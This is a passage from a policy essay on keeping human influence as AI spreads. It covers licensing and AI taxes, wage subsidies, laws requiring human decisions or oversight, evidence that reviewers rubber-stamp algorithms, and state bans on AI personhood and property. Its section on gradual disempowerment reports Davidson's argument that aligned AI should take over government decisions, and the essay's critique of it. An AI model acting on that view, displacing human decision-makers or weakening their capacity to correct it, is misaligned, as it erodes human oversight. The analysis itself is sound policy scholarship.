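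He points out that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He also cites Starbucks, which tried running its cafes with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

There is less evidence on how much extra people will pay for human work. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints after reading how much AI had been involved in making them. Being told that a print was the only copy, rather than one of many, raised bids by 44 percent for human-made art and by 21 percent for AI-generated art. But these figures measure what people pay for exclusivity, not how much more they would pay for a human-made print than an AI-generated one. Results for art prints also may not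 apply to services such as nursing, or to everyday goods such as paper.

Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer humans if machines became very capable. If an AI system matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour, he doubts that many people would insist on a human. He thinks choosing the AI would be even easier with a sick child. His model can include a human touch that is hard to replace, but this only raises the ceiling on the wage, because the human can charge more if a machine needs a great deal of extra compute to make up for lacking that touch.

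Imas accepts that labour's share of income may shrink and claims only that it won't reach zero, which is more modest than his title might suggest. He also warns that poor countries, which have grown by making goods for rich ones, may not benefit from the change. Customers need money to act on their preferences, so if most income goes to the owners of machines, the number of human tutors and cooks will depend largely on how many those owners want. People who rely on a few rich households for their living would probably not have much independence.

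### What licences do to pay and prices

Occupational licensing provides the most useful evidence of what happens when a law restricts who may do a job. About one in five employed American adults holds a licence. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses differences in licensing rules between states, such as Minnesota's licensing of dental assistants, which Wisconsin does not require.

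They used a national survey that has asked about licences since 2015 to calculate the share of each occupation's workers who held a licence in each state. They then examined pay, hours and employment where that share was unusually high for both the occupation and the state. This method relies on licensing differing between states for more or less arbitrary reasons. If Minnesota licensed dental assistants because they were already unusual there, the comparison could be misleading.

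Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing an occupation raises its wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, but cuts employment by 29 percent. Multiplying the three effects (1.15 × 1.03 × 0.71) gives about 0.84, so licensing reduces the occupation's total earnings by roughly 16 percent, even though each remaining worker earns more.

They also estimate that licensing reduces the combined gains of workers and consumers from the service by about 12 percent. Workers bear about 70 percent of this loss because their higher wages make up for only 60 percent of the cost of the required training. Consumers bear the other 30 percent. They pay higher prices, but they value the licensed service more, which offsets about 80 percent of the increase. People already in the occupation often support licensing, partly because they can gain from it if the law exempts them from the new training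 and only later entrants have to pay for it.

These results apply to occupations that only some states license. Every state licenses doctors, so Kleiner and Soltas cannot compare states that do with states that don't. When they extend their analysis to occupations that every state licenses, they estimate that licensing raises what customers are willing to pay by about 50 percent and leaves people better off overall. For occupations that no state licenses, they estimate no effect on willingness to pay. A legislature reserving work for humans would therefore do least harm where customers have good reason to care who does it.

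*A Response to "New Closed Shop"* (Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons, 2018) reports that earlier studies also generally found lower employment and higher wages after licensing, and usually higher prices. Kleiner is an author of both papers, so they are not entirely independent.

An ordinary licence reduces employment because it keeps out other people, whereas a rule against AI keeps out machines and so should raise demand for human workers. Illinois combined the two by reserving therapy for licensed professionals. If AI therapy would otherwise have taken half of the state's clients, the law protects many jobs. But therapists take years to train, so for some time a surge in demand would mostly raise fees and lengthen waiting lists. A state could keep fees down by making it easier to qualify, but this would lower existing therapists' pay, and they would probably object.

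### Taxing AI instead

Governments could instead let companies choose between people and machines but change the cost of each. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* describes one such plan. Bores, a New York politician who co-wrote the state's law on advanced AI, proposed it in April 2026 while running for Congress as a Democrat. It would pay Americans directly if AI displaced a meaningful number of workers. It would also fund training, education and government oversight of AI.

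The plan, which is not law, would raise money through a "modest" tax on tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill the use of their models. The government would also take shares in leading AI companies and change tax rules that reward investment in AI when it leads to less work. Bores compares the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. He thinks governments must act before wealth becomes too concentrated for them to act at all, which is also the argument of the position paper on token taxes mentioned earlier.

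A tax on AI could raise money, but it probably wouldn't save many jobs. Suppose a worker costs a paper mill $50,000 a year and a machine can do his job for $20,000. The tax on the machine has to exceed 150 percent before the mill saves money by keeping him. If better technology cuts the machine's cost to $5,000, the tax has to exceed 900 percent. A tax high enough to save his job raises no revenue from the machine, because the mill doesn't buy it, so a government has to decide whether it mainly wants revenue or jobs.

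Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, set out which taxes would raise revenue with the least damage in each of two future stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but humans still consume most of the output. Wage taxes then raise less and less revenue, so Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments rely mainly on taxing consumption. A token tax fits this stage if it applies only to final customers. A household that pays for an AI tutor would owe the tax, but a paper mill that uses AI in production would not. Taxes on robots or computing hardware would discourage productive investment, so Korinek and Lockwood treat them as a second choice.

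In the second stage, AI systems produce most things and use a growing share of them for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption then misses much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to deciding how much of a growing forest to harvest each year. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on these systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent.

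This advice is about raising revenue, and it can conflict with preserving human work. A token tax that exempts business use gives the mill no reason to keep any papermakers. To influence that decision, the tax must fall on the machines that companies use in production, which Korinek and Lockwood advise against in the first stage. They note one exception, from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. When redistributing money is costly, a tax on labour-replacing technology can encourage inventors to build tools that make workers more productive. But this stops working once human labour has lost most of its value.

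Restrepo and Korinek both sit on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company. Restrepo joined in May 2025, and Korinek's seat is unpaid. The Brookings Institution, which published the tax paper, says Anthropic had no input into it.

### What to tax, and where

A government that taxes tokens must define a token, but each AI company decides how its models split text into tokens. A company could halve its tax bill by redesigning its model to use half as many tokens for the same text, without changing the product. A token from a cheap model would also carry the same tax as one from a model that costs a hundred times more to run. Taxing the price of tokens instead would fix this, but a bank that runs a free model on its own computers pays nobody for its tokens, so there would be no price to tax.

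A tax on AI revenue has a similar problem. If an insurer uses AI to set premiums, answer the phone and detect fraud, nobody can say how much of its income is due to AI. A robot tax needs a definition of "robot" that includes a mill's new machines but not its old conveyor belts. Companies will have an incentive to build products that fall just outside any definition.

Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing final customers, which avoids part of this problem because governments could collect the tax through existing sales or value-added taxes. Governments would still have to distinguish business from private use, and a freelance translator might use one subscription both for her work and for planning her holidays.

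The same choice determines how easily companies can avoid the tax by moving. A tax on final consumption applies where the customer lives, so an AI company gains nothing by moving its servers abroad, provided the government can make foreign sellers register and pay. A tax on machines used in production does the most to protect jobs, but it applies where the machines are, so it also gives companies the most reason to leave. Suppose the mill replaces 200 workers with AI that costs $20,000 a year per worker replaced, and faces the 150 percent tax from the earlier example. The tax costs it $6 million a year. If moving to an untaxed country would cost less than that per year, averaged over the life of the new plant, the mill would save money by leaving. It could also stay where it is and buy its AI from a data centre abroad, unless the tax covered imported services as well.

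Taxing rents, the profits above what a company needed to make an investment worthwhile, would do less to drive companies away, if governments could identify them. In theory, a government can tax rents very heavily without discouraging investment. But rents are hard to identify because, as Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge, a huge profit may be the reward for a risky investment that failed for most companies.

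### Paying employers to keep people

A wage subsidy lowers the cost of employing people. If a papermaker costs $50,000 a year and the machine that could replace him costs $20,000, a subsidy of slightly more than $30,000 a year makes him cheaper than the machine. For 200 workers, the government pays about $6 million a year. If the machine's cost falls to $5,000, that rises to about $9 million. Unlike reserving the work for humans, a subsidy doesn't raise the price of paper, and it spreads the cost across all taxpayers. Because the subsidy appears in the budget, voters can see how much it costs, and politicians can cut it.

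Some of the money would be wasted. If the mill would have kept 50 of the 200 workers anyway, the $6 million saves only 150 jobs, at $40,000 each. As with staffing minimums, an employer could also keep people on the payroll with almost nothing to do.

Korinek and Juelfs question whether governments should try to preserve work. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, they consider how a planner seeking the greatest total welfare would divide work and income as machines improved. The planner would gradually phase out work, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, because they gain most from leisure. Korinek and Lockwood cite a related result that governments should make payments conditional on work only if work benefits people in ways they overlook.

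This is a serious objection to subsidising dull jobs for their own sake. But the planner in the model can be trusted to keep paying people who no longer work, and a real government may be less reliable. If work gives people influence over the state, each person who stops working slightly weakens everyone's claim on future payments. No individual papermaker has reason to consider that when deciding whether to retire. Preserving this influence could therefore be one of the benefits of work that people fail to take into account, although neither paper mentions it. The argument works only if the subsidised job gives people influence.

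### Whether protected workers can bargain

A strike hurts an employer only through the loss of the strikers' work. In the economy Restrepo models, that loss is never more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If a paper mill can hire that compute by the hour, a strike by its workers would only slightly change the owners' costs. Restrepo ends his paper by writing that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

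A subsidised papermaker is in much the same position. The mill employs him because the subsidy makes him cheap, and it can switch to the machine if he walks out. He can still put pressure on politicians as a voter, but so could anyone who receives an AI dividend. Money gives people some explicit influence, and an unconditional dividend might give them more than a subsidised job would, because it leaves them more time. But the government would be paying the people who are supposed to keep it in check, as it does in states that depend on oil revenue.

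Shares in AI companies may be more secure than an annual payment, because a legislature can cut a benefit in its next budget but would find it harder to confiscate shares that people already own. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public investment funds and "Universal Basic Capital", under which every citizen would own a stake in AI companies. The returns would grow automatically if AI did.

Of these policies, only reserving work for humans makes employers need workers. But workers have to act together to use that as bargaining power, and those whose jobs are most exposed to AI are badly placed to do so. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), just under 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised.

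The government can also lift the rule that reserves the work for humans, as Oregon did during emergencies with its ban on self-service petrol. It would be under the most pressure to do so when a strike did the most damage. If power station workers walked out and caused a blackout, for example, the government could end it by letting available machines do their work.

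## Decisions and public offices reserved for humans

AI could make some decisions that public officials now make, such as whether to let machines run a power station during a strike. The law can keep people involved in public decisions through three kinds of rule. An office rule reserves public roles for humans, such as serving as mayor or voting for one. A decision rule allows only a human to settle a particular matter, such as whether to refuse someone medical treatment. A sign-off rule lets AI prepare a decision but requires a named human to approve it.

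These rules require very different amounts of human thought. Under an office rule, a human mayor can do whatever a chatbot recommends. Under a decision rule, a doctor must reach her own conclusion, although she may read an AI summary first. Under a sign-off rule, an official might only accept or reject a finished proposal.

One reason to keep people in government jobs, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that officials apply the law with some discretion, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. This reason holds regardless of how well people make decisions. A government that wants to clear a town square by force needs officers willing to do it. If machines can do the job, the government no longer has to worry about officers refusing.

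### Who may vote and hold office

Election laws rarely say that a candidate must be human, because legislators had no reason to consider anything else. They usually require citizenship and a minimum age, which rules out software. But companies have a role in some elections. Under the City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002, businesses in London's financial district appoint voters for local elections, and those with more workers may appoint more. The voters are people, but a bank that automated its offices would have fewer voters to appoint.

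In 2024 Victor Miller tried to put a chatbot on the ballot for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. He had built the chatbot, VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), on OpenAI's ChatGPT and promised to carry out its decisions if he won. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that a candidate must be a qualified elector, meaning a person entitled to vote. Local officials listed Miller under his own name instead. OpenAI cut off the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, but Miller kept running. He received 327 votes in the August primary, about 3 percent, and did not reach the general election.

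The law kept the chatbot off the ballot but did not stop Miller from promising to obey it. If he had won, he would have held the office and signed the documents, which would have satisfied the office rule even if he never made a decision himself.

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", Tirana Times (2025) reported. But Article 3 of the president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so a human still had to answer for what it did. Diella began as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. According to experts cited by Ameesha S in *AI Avatar 'Diella' Appointed As World's First Virtual Minister* (2026), it still works as one and doesn't decide anything on its own.

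Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the president's decrees. Their party argued that only real people may hold government office and that an algorithm cannot answer to citizens, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. It found that the lawmakers lacked standing, that the disputed provisions had no constitutional effect of their own, and that the case did not concern a specific office-holder whose eligibility it could review, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). It added that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

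Rama therefore kept his virtual minister, but the ruling provides little support for letting software govern. If Diella has no powers of its own, a contract awarded with its help is still the act of a human official.

Those officials may be the weak point. In December 2025, prosecutors put the director of the agency that runs Diella and her deputy under house arrest. Kosmo reports allegations that the two steered contracts to favoured companies and threatened competitors. This isn't evidence that Diella itself favoured anyone, but using a minister that cannot take bribes offers little protection if the people who run it are still able to take them. Critics cited in Watson's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin «Diella» muss vor Gericht* also complain that outsiders cannot inspect Diella's source code.

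### A right to a human decision

Some rules require human involvement in particular decisions, regardless of who holds the office. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

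Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities say a company can't avoid it by having, for example, a bank employee click "refuse" whenever the software recommends it. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, so Article 22 can apply to the agency even when a bank sends the rejection letter. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company risks a much larger penalty than under the Illinois therapy law.

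Several American states have narrower rules for health insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to review treatment requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse a request as medically unnecessary. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making these refusals, even in part. California has also passed AB 1979, which stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

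The insurance laws let software approve requests but reserve refusals for people. This keeps costs down and has a doctor decide the cases where a mistake would hurt the patient most. But it preserves less human influence than it may seem to, because software could end up deciding every case except those it flags for refusal.

### Laws that require human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

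But the Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output. The exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing and border control.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force a few days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Companies therefore do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

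California came closer to requiring true human sign-off with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains that an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the result. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds misleading.

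National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) illustrates how the Act should work with an example in which software examines timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. A reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can no longer use the report to dismiss her. But the Act also lets reviewers corroborate a result from the data that the software used, and a reviewer who only reread the timecards would find the same absences and confirm the mistake.

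The Act doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might skip the review by claiming that the software's score was only one consideration. To make this harder, the Act puts the burden of proof on the employer once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing if it relied primarily on the system.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $60 of a manager's time, the evasion condition implies that skipping it pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 12 percent. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, so a company that skipped thousands of reviews would risk more than the civil penalties.

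Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). The new Act requires human review only for discipline and dismissal. A union can waive the Act in a contract that meets certain conditions, so it could trade human review for higher pay, much as West Coast dockworkers accepted automation.

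### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

All of these laws assume that a human who checks a machine's work will notice its mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, questioned this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that restricted solely automated decisions, stressed that officials could disagree with the software, or required meaningful human input. He concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them, because they often follow bad advice and override good advice.

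Green also thinks such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and then blame the official when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

The best-known example of empty approval comes from the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether Cigna accepted each test for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, since the reviews took place after treatment.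 The software was much simpler than current AI. Still, nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures can't have reflected much medical judgement.

Better reviewers might do better, but recent experiments are discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored about 73 percent, while those who received sound advice scored 85 percent. All 44 had been trained to use AI critically and were free to ignore the advice.

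Human reviewers also miss unfairness in AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favoured candidates of one race, people followed them about 90 percent of the time.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant answered correctly. In the first of their three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong, than among people who had no assistant. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their performance, but their accuracy still depended on whether the assistant was right.

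These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for some jobs. The puzzle-solvers had little at stake, and the doctors were working from written cases rather than seeing patients. An experienced official who knows where a particular system tends to fail might catch more of its errors. But real reviewers get tired, and if the system is usually right, they may go weeks without seeing a mistake.

### What a reviewer needs

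A reviewer first needs enough time. Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months took 1.2 seconds each, or 100 hours in total, which is less than half of one doctor's working time in that period. If a doctor instead needed five minutes to compare each claim with the patient's notes, the same caseload would take 25,000 hours. Assuming a full-time reviewer spends 1,600 hours a year on cases, or about 267 every two months, the insurer would need 94 doctors. At 15 minutes per case, it would need 281.

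At $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, so reviewing 1.8 million denials a year costs $22.5 million. This gives an insurer a strong reason to hurry its doctors. A law could set a minimum time per case, but a doctor can leave a file open on her screen while doing something else.

She also needs information that the AI hasn't already filtered. If she sees only the AI's summary, she can check whether the conclusion follows from it, but not whether the summary omits something important. One safeguard is to have reviewers record a provisional view before they see the recommendation. This takes longer, so the AI saves much less labour than intended.

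People's authority to reject an algorithm's recommendation matters little if they can be punished for doing so. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length an algorithm predicted. Employees who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth said the algorithm did not make coverage decisions, but such a target leaves staff little room to depart from the algorithm's predictions.

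Even a little extra work can discourage reviewers from flagging errors. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that AI had extracted from documents. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong put less effort into the task and accepted more incorrect figures. Many offices similarly require officials to write a justification for rejecting a proposal but not for approving it.

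Inspectors can test how carefully a reviewer checks an AI's decisions by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many she finds. Her approval rate alone is not enough, because if the AI is right 99 percent of the time, a careful reviewer and a careless one will both approve nearly everything. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of fake weapons into their X-ray scans. A law could require agencies to publish the results and suspend the AI system if reviewers miss too many errors.

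### Whether aligned AI should decide instead

Having people properly review decisions, rather than just sign off on them, is expensive and may not improve the decisions. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so involving a human can make decisions worse when the AI is better.

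Davidson builds a broader objection on this possibility in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and expects that we will come to see human decisions as a security risk, much as we would if a ten-year-old were in charge. He argues that truly aligned AI systems would govern better than we do and could even increase our effective control over events. He thinks it matters much less who makes decisions than whether they are good for people or are what people would have wanted.

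Ignoring this objection could harm many people. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 6 percent of disability claims and an aligned AI system would wrongly refuse only 2 percent. In a country with 500,000 claims a year, reserving the decision for officials would deny 20,000 more people each year the money they are owed.

Kulveit replies in the comments by asking whom the government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, he expects humans to end up rubber-stamping its decisions, with nobody holding real power over the state. If it serves particular people, such as the president, a republic could turn into a personal dictatorship. Davidson answers that leaders would foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals, and that an AI loyal to the state might pursue the state's formal duty to protect its people. He concedes that before handing decisions to an AI, we should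 perhaps require more than that it doesn't seek power.

Davidson's answer assumes that leaders could still recognise a problem and correct it, but they may lose that ability even if AI makes good decisions. The mill town's council might let AI write its budget and get excellent budgets for ten years. In that time, the staff who used to write them might retire without the council replacing them. Suppose the residents then want a larger clinic, even if it means less support for the mill, and the AI advises against it. The council could still vote for the clinic, but nobody in the town could draft another budget or tell whether the AI's objections were sound, so the residents would have lost much of their power to change course.

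There is some evidence that skills fade in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics. After the clinics introduced AI for some procedures, the share of these unaided examinations in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28 to 22 percent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

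In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that deliberation in government weakens through disuse, so the law should reserve some important decisions for people even if AI would decide better. His simulations suggest that milder safeguards only delay the loss of human capacity, which takes 25 to 35 years instead of 15 to 20. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't a forecast for any real government.

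Davidson could reply that people don't need to keep every skill. The council could ask a second AI system for an alternative budget, and an aligned system should help the residents overrule it. This is a good answer if the residents can tell which systems are aligned. If they can't, the second system may just repeat the first one's mistake.

A legislature could let AI settle individual benefit claims, where better decisions help people immediately and mistakes can be corrected on appeal. It could still reserve for humans the decisions that determine who can make later decisions, such as appointing judges, ordering the use of force, and renewing or ending an AI system's authority.

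To keep their skills, officials could also decide a random 2 percent of benefit claims without AI. At the error rates above, these 10,000 claims would produce 400 more wrongful refusals a year than if AI had decided them. The agency could have AI check the officials' refusals, but only after the officials had decided.

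## Bans on AI owning property

Owning property gives people influence even when nobody needs their work. The owner of a paper mill can decide what it makes and how to spend the profit, even if machines do all the work. Davidson expects that some people would keep power after wages disappear, mainly for this reason. A ban on AI ownership would use the law to protect this source of human influence by barring AI systems from holding property in their own name.

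### What ownership requires

An owner has rights that a court will enforce against other people, such as the right to use a thing, keep others away from it or sell it. Only a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and duties in its own name, can have these rights. Companies and cities are legal persons, as humans are. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two theories of what makes something a legal person. Under the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, so almost anything could qualify. The bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of separate capacities, such as holding basic rights and being liable for harm.

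On either theory, a legislature could let software own property. So far no court or government has recognised an AI system as a person. The one doubtful exception is Saudi Arabia, which announced at a technology investment conference in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen.

Software is therefore property. Suppose the mill's purchasing program earns $1 million trading timber. The money belongs to whoever holds the account. If the mill's owner promised to let the program keep the money, he could break that promise and the program could not sue him.

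A statute against AI personhood keeps current law as it is, but makes it harder for courts and local governments to change later. Courts probably need little restraint. Liebman notes that American judges have consistently refused to treat animals as persons, and have often told campaigners to ask a legislature instead. But about fifty American municipalities have given nature some form of rights, starting with Tamaqua Borough in Pennsylvania in 2006.

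A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute that bans AI from owning property, and one state cannot control what other states do. Idaho courts normally recognise companies formed elsewhere, but if another state let software own a company, they would have to decide whether to recognise it.

### The state laws and bills

| State | Status | What the text denies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Personhood |
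| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | No outright ban; defines "person" for reading state statutes |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Personhood, defined to include the rights of individuals and other persons |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Inclusion in the word "person" in the state code |
| Ohio (HB 469) | Bill, in a House committee in April 2026 | Personhood, property, company office and marriage |
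| Missouri (HB 1769) | Bill, 2026 | Personhood, property, company office and marriage |
| Oklahoma (HB 3546) | Bill, passed the House in 2026 but stalled in the Senate | Personhood |
| Kentucky | Proposal for 2027 | Personhood, and use as a shield from criminal liability |

None of the four enacted laws is written as a property ban. The Idaho statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Personhood Status*, provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood" but doesn't define the word. A judge who accepted the bundle theory might conclude that giving an AI the right to hold a bank account doesn't grant it personhood. The Utah Legislature (2024) made that conclusion harder to reach by defining legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person. Owning property is one of those rights, so the personhood ban presumably covers it.

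North Dakota's original bill would have denied personhood to AI, animals and corporations, but Liebman points out that legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person". The state still often appears on lists of states with a ban, including those in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

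Tennessee's law is also a definition, which excludes AI from the term "person". The original bill also excluded AI from "life" and "natural person", but the Senate removed those terms, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The bill became law as Public Chapter 781, according to FastDemocracy. If a Tennessee statute allows any "person" to do something, that permission now excludes software. A later statute could still give AI systems a right by naming them.

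The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the clearest example of an ownership ban. It would prohibit AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including land, patents, bank accounts and digital assets. It would also bar them from marrying or serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and would void any attempt to appoint them to those company roles. The Missouri House of Representatives considered a bill with nearly the same wording. Another Missouri House bill, *HB 721* from 2025, followed Utah's approach and barred only AI personhood.

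The Ohio bill also assigns ownership of everything an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. These could be three different people. Suppose the mill hires a contractor to run an AI company's model, and the model invents a better coating for paper. The developer, the contractor and the mill would each have an argument for owning the invention.

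The same clause covers assets that an AI system only manages. Read literally, it would give a saver's pension to the firm whose software invests it. A court would probably avoid that result, and legislators could prevent it by adding a sentence. But the example supports a complaint about the Senate version of Missouri's bill. A Missouri Chamber of Commerce representative told senators that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and discourage investment, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*.

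### Laws written with rivers and car crashes in mind

Few sponsors of these measures had gradual disempowerment in mind. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, an Associated Press report in East Idaho News, describes her bill mainly as an attempt to prevent environmental protections based on personhood. Utah's list of things that cannot be persons includes bodies of water and atmospheric gases. A Washington legislator introduced a bill with the same list three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river.

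Sponsors who do focus on AI mostly argue from liability. Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's bill, worries that the maker of a self-driving car could blame the car for a crash. He says in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Ohio's sponsor wants courts to hold the human responsible rather than "some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). He also opposes AI personhood because he believes humans are made in the image of God.

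Most of these sponsors are Republicans, but Adrielle Camuel, who announced the Kentucky proposal, is a Democrat. According to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026), she wants to prevent people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability. The Tennessee sponsors' reasons relate more closely to human influence. *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House Republicans, 2026) cites companies that appointed AI chief executives and candidates who tried to run chatbots for office.

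The liability argument is a good one. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank asks what would happen if AI systems had limited liability, as companies do (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). Because a new AI entity costs almost nothing to create, an owner could divide one business among many entities that each hold very little money. If a haulier with 100 driverless trucks made each truck a separate legal person with $20,000 in the bank, a family that suffered $3 million of harm in a crash could collect only $20,000, unless a court made the haulier or the truck's developer pay the rest.

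Zucca argues that requiring each entity to hold a minimum amount of capital would not solve this, because even entities made up of a few units keep most of the protection. Many entities would also run on the same model, so one defect could bankrupt them all at once.

Some scholars draw the opposite conclusion about liability. According to Liebman, they argue that personhood would let courts hold an AI system responsible when nobody could have foreseen what it would do. This approach would probably require AI property rights, because the system would need assets to pay damages.

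These laws were mostly designed to address liability, which only requires that a company with enough money be responsible for the AI. Preventing human disempowerment also depends on who controls that company, and the laws don't limit what companies can own.

### How quickly AI-held wealth could grow

Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, but don't calculate what would happen without a restriction. A simple model shows why someone might want to act early. Suppose AI systems own 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows d percentage points a year faster than people's. After t years, the human share is

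0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 e^(dt)),

where e is about 2.718 and d is written as a decimal, so that 5 points is 0.05. The human share falls to half when e^(dt) reaches 99, which happens when dt is about 4.6. At 5 points a year, this takes about 92 years. At 20 points, it takes 23.

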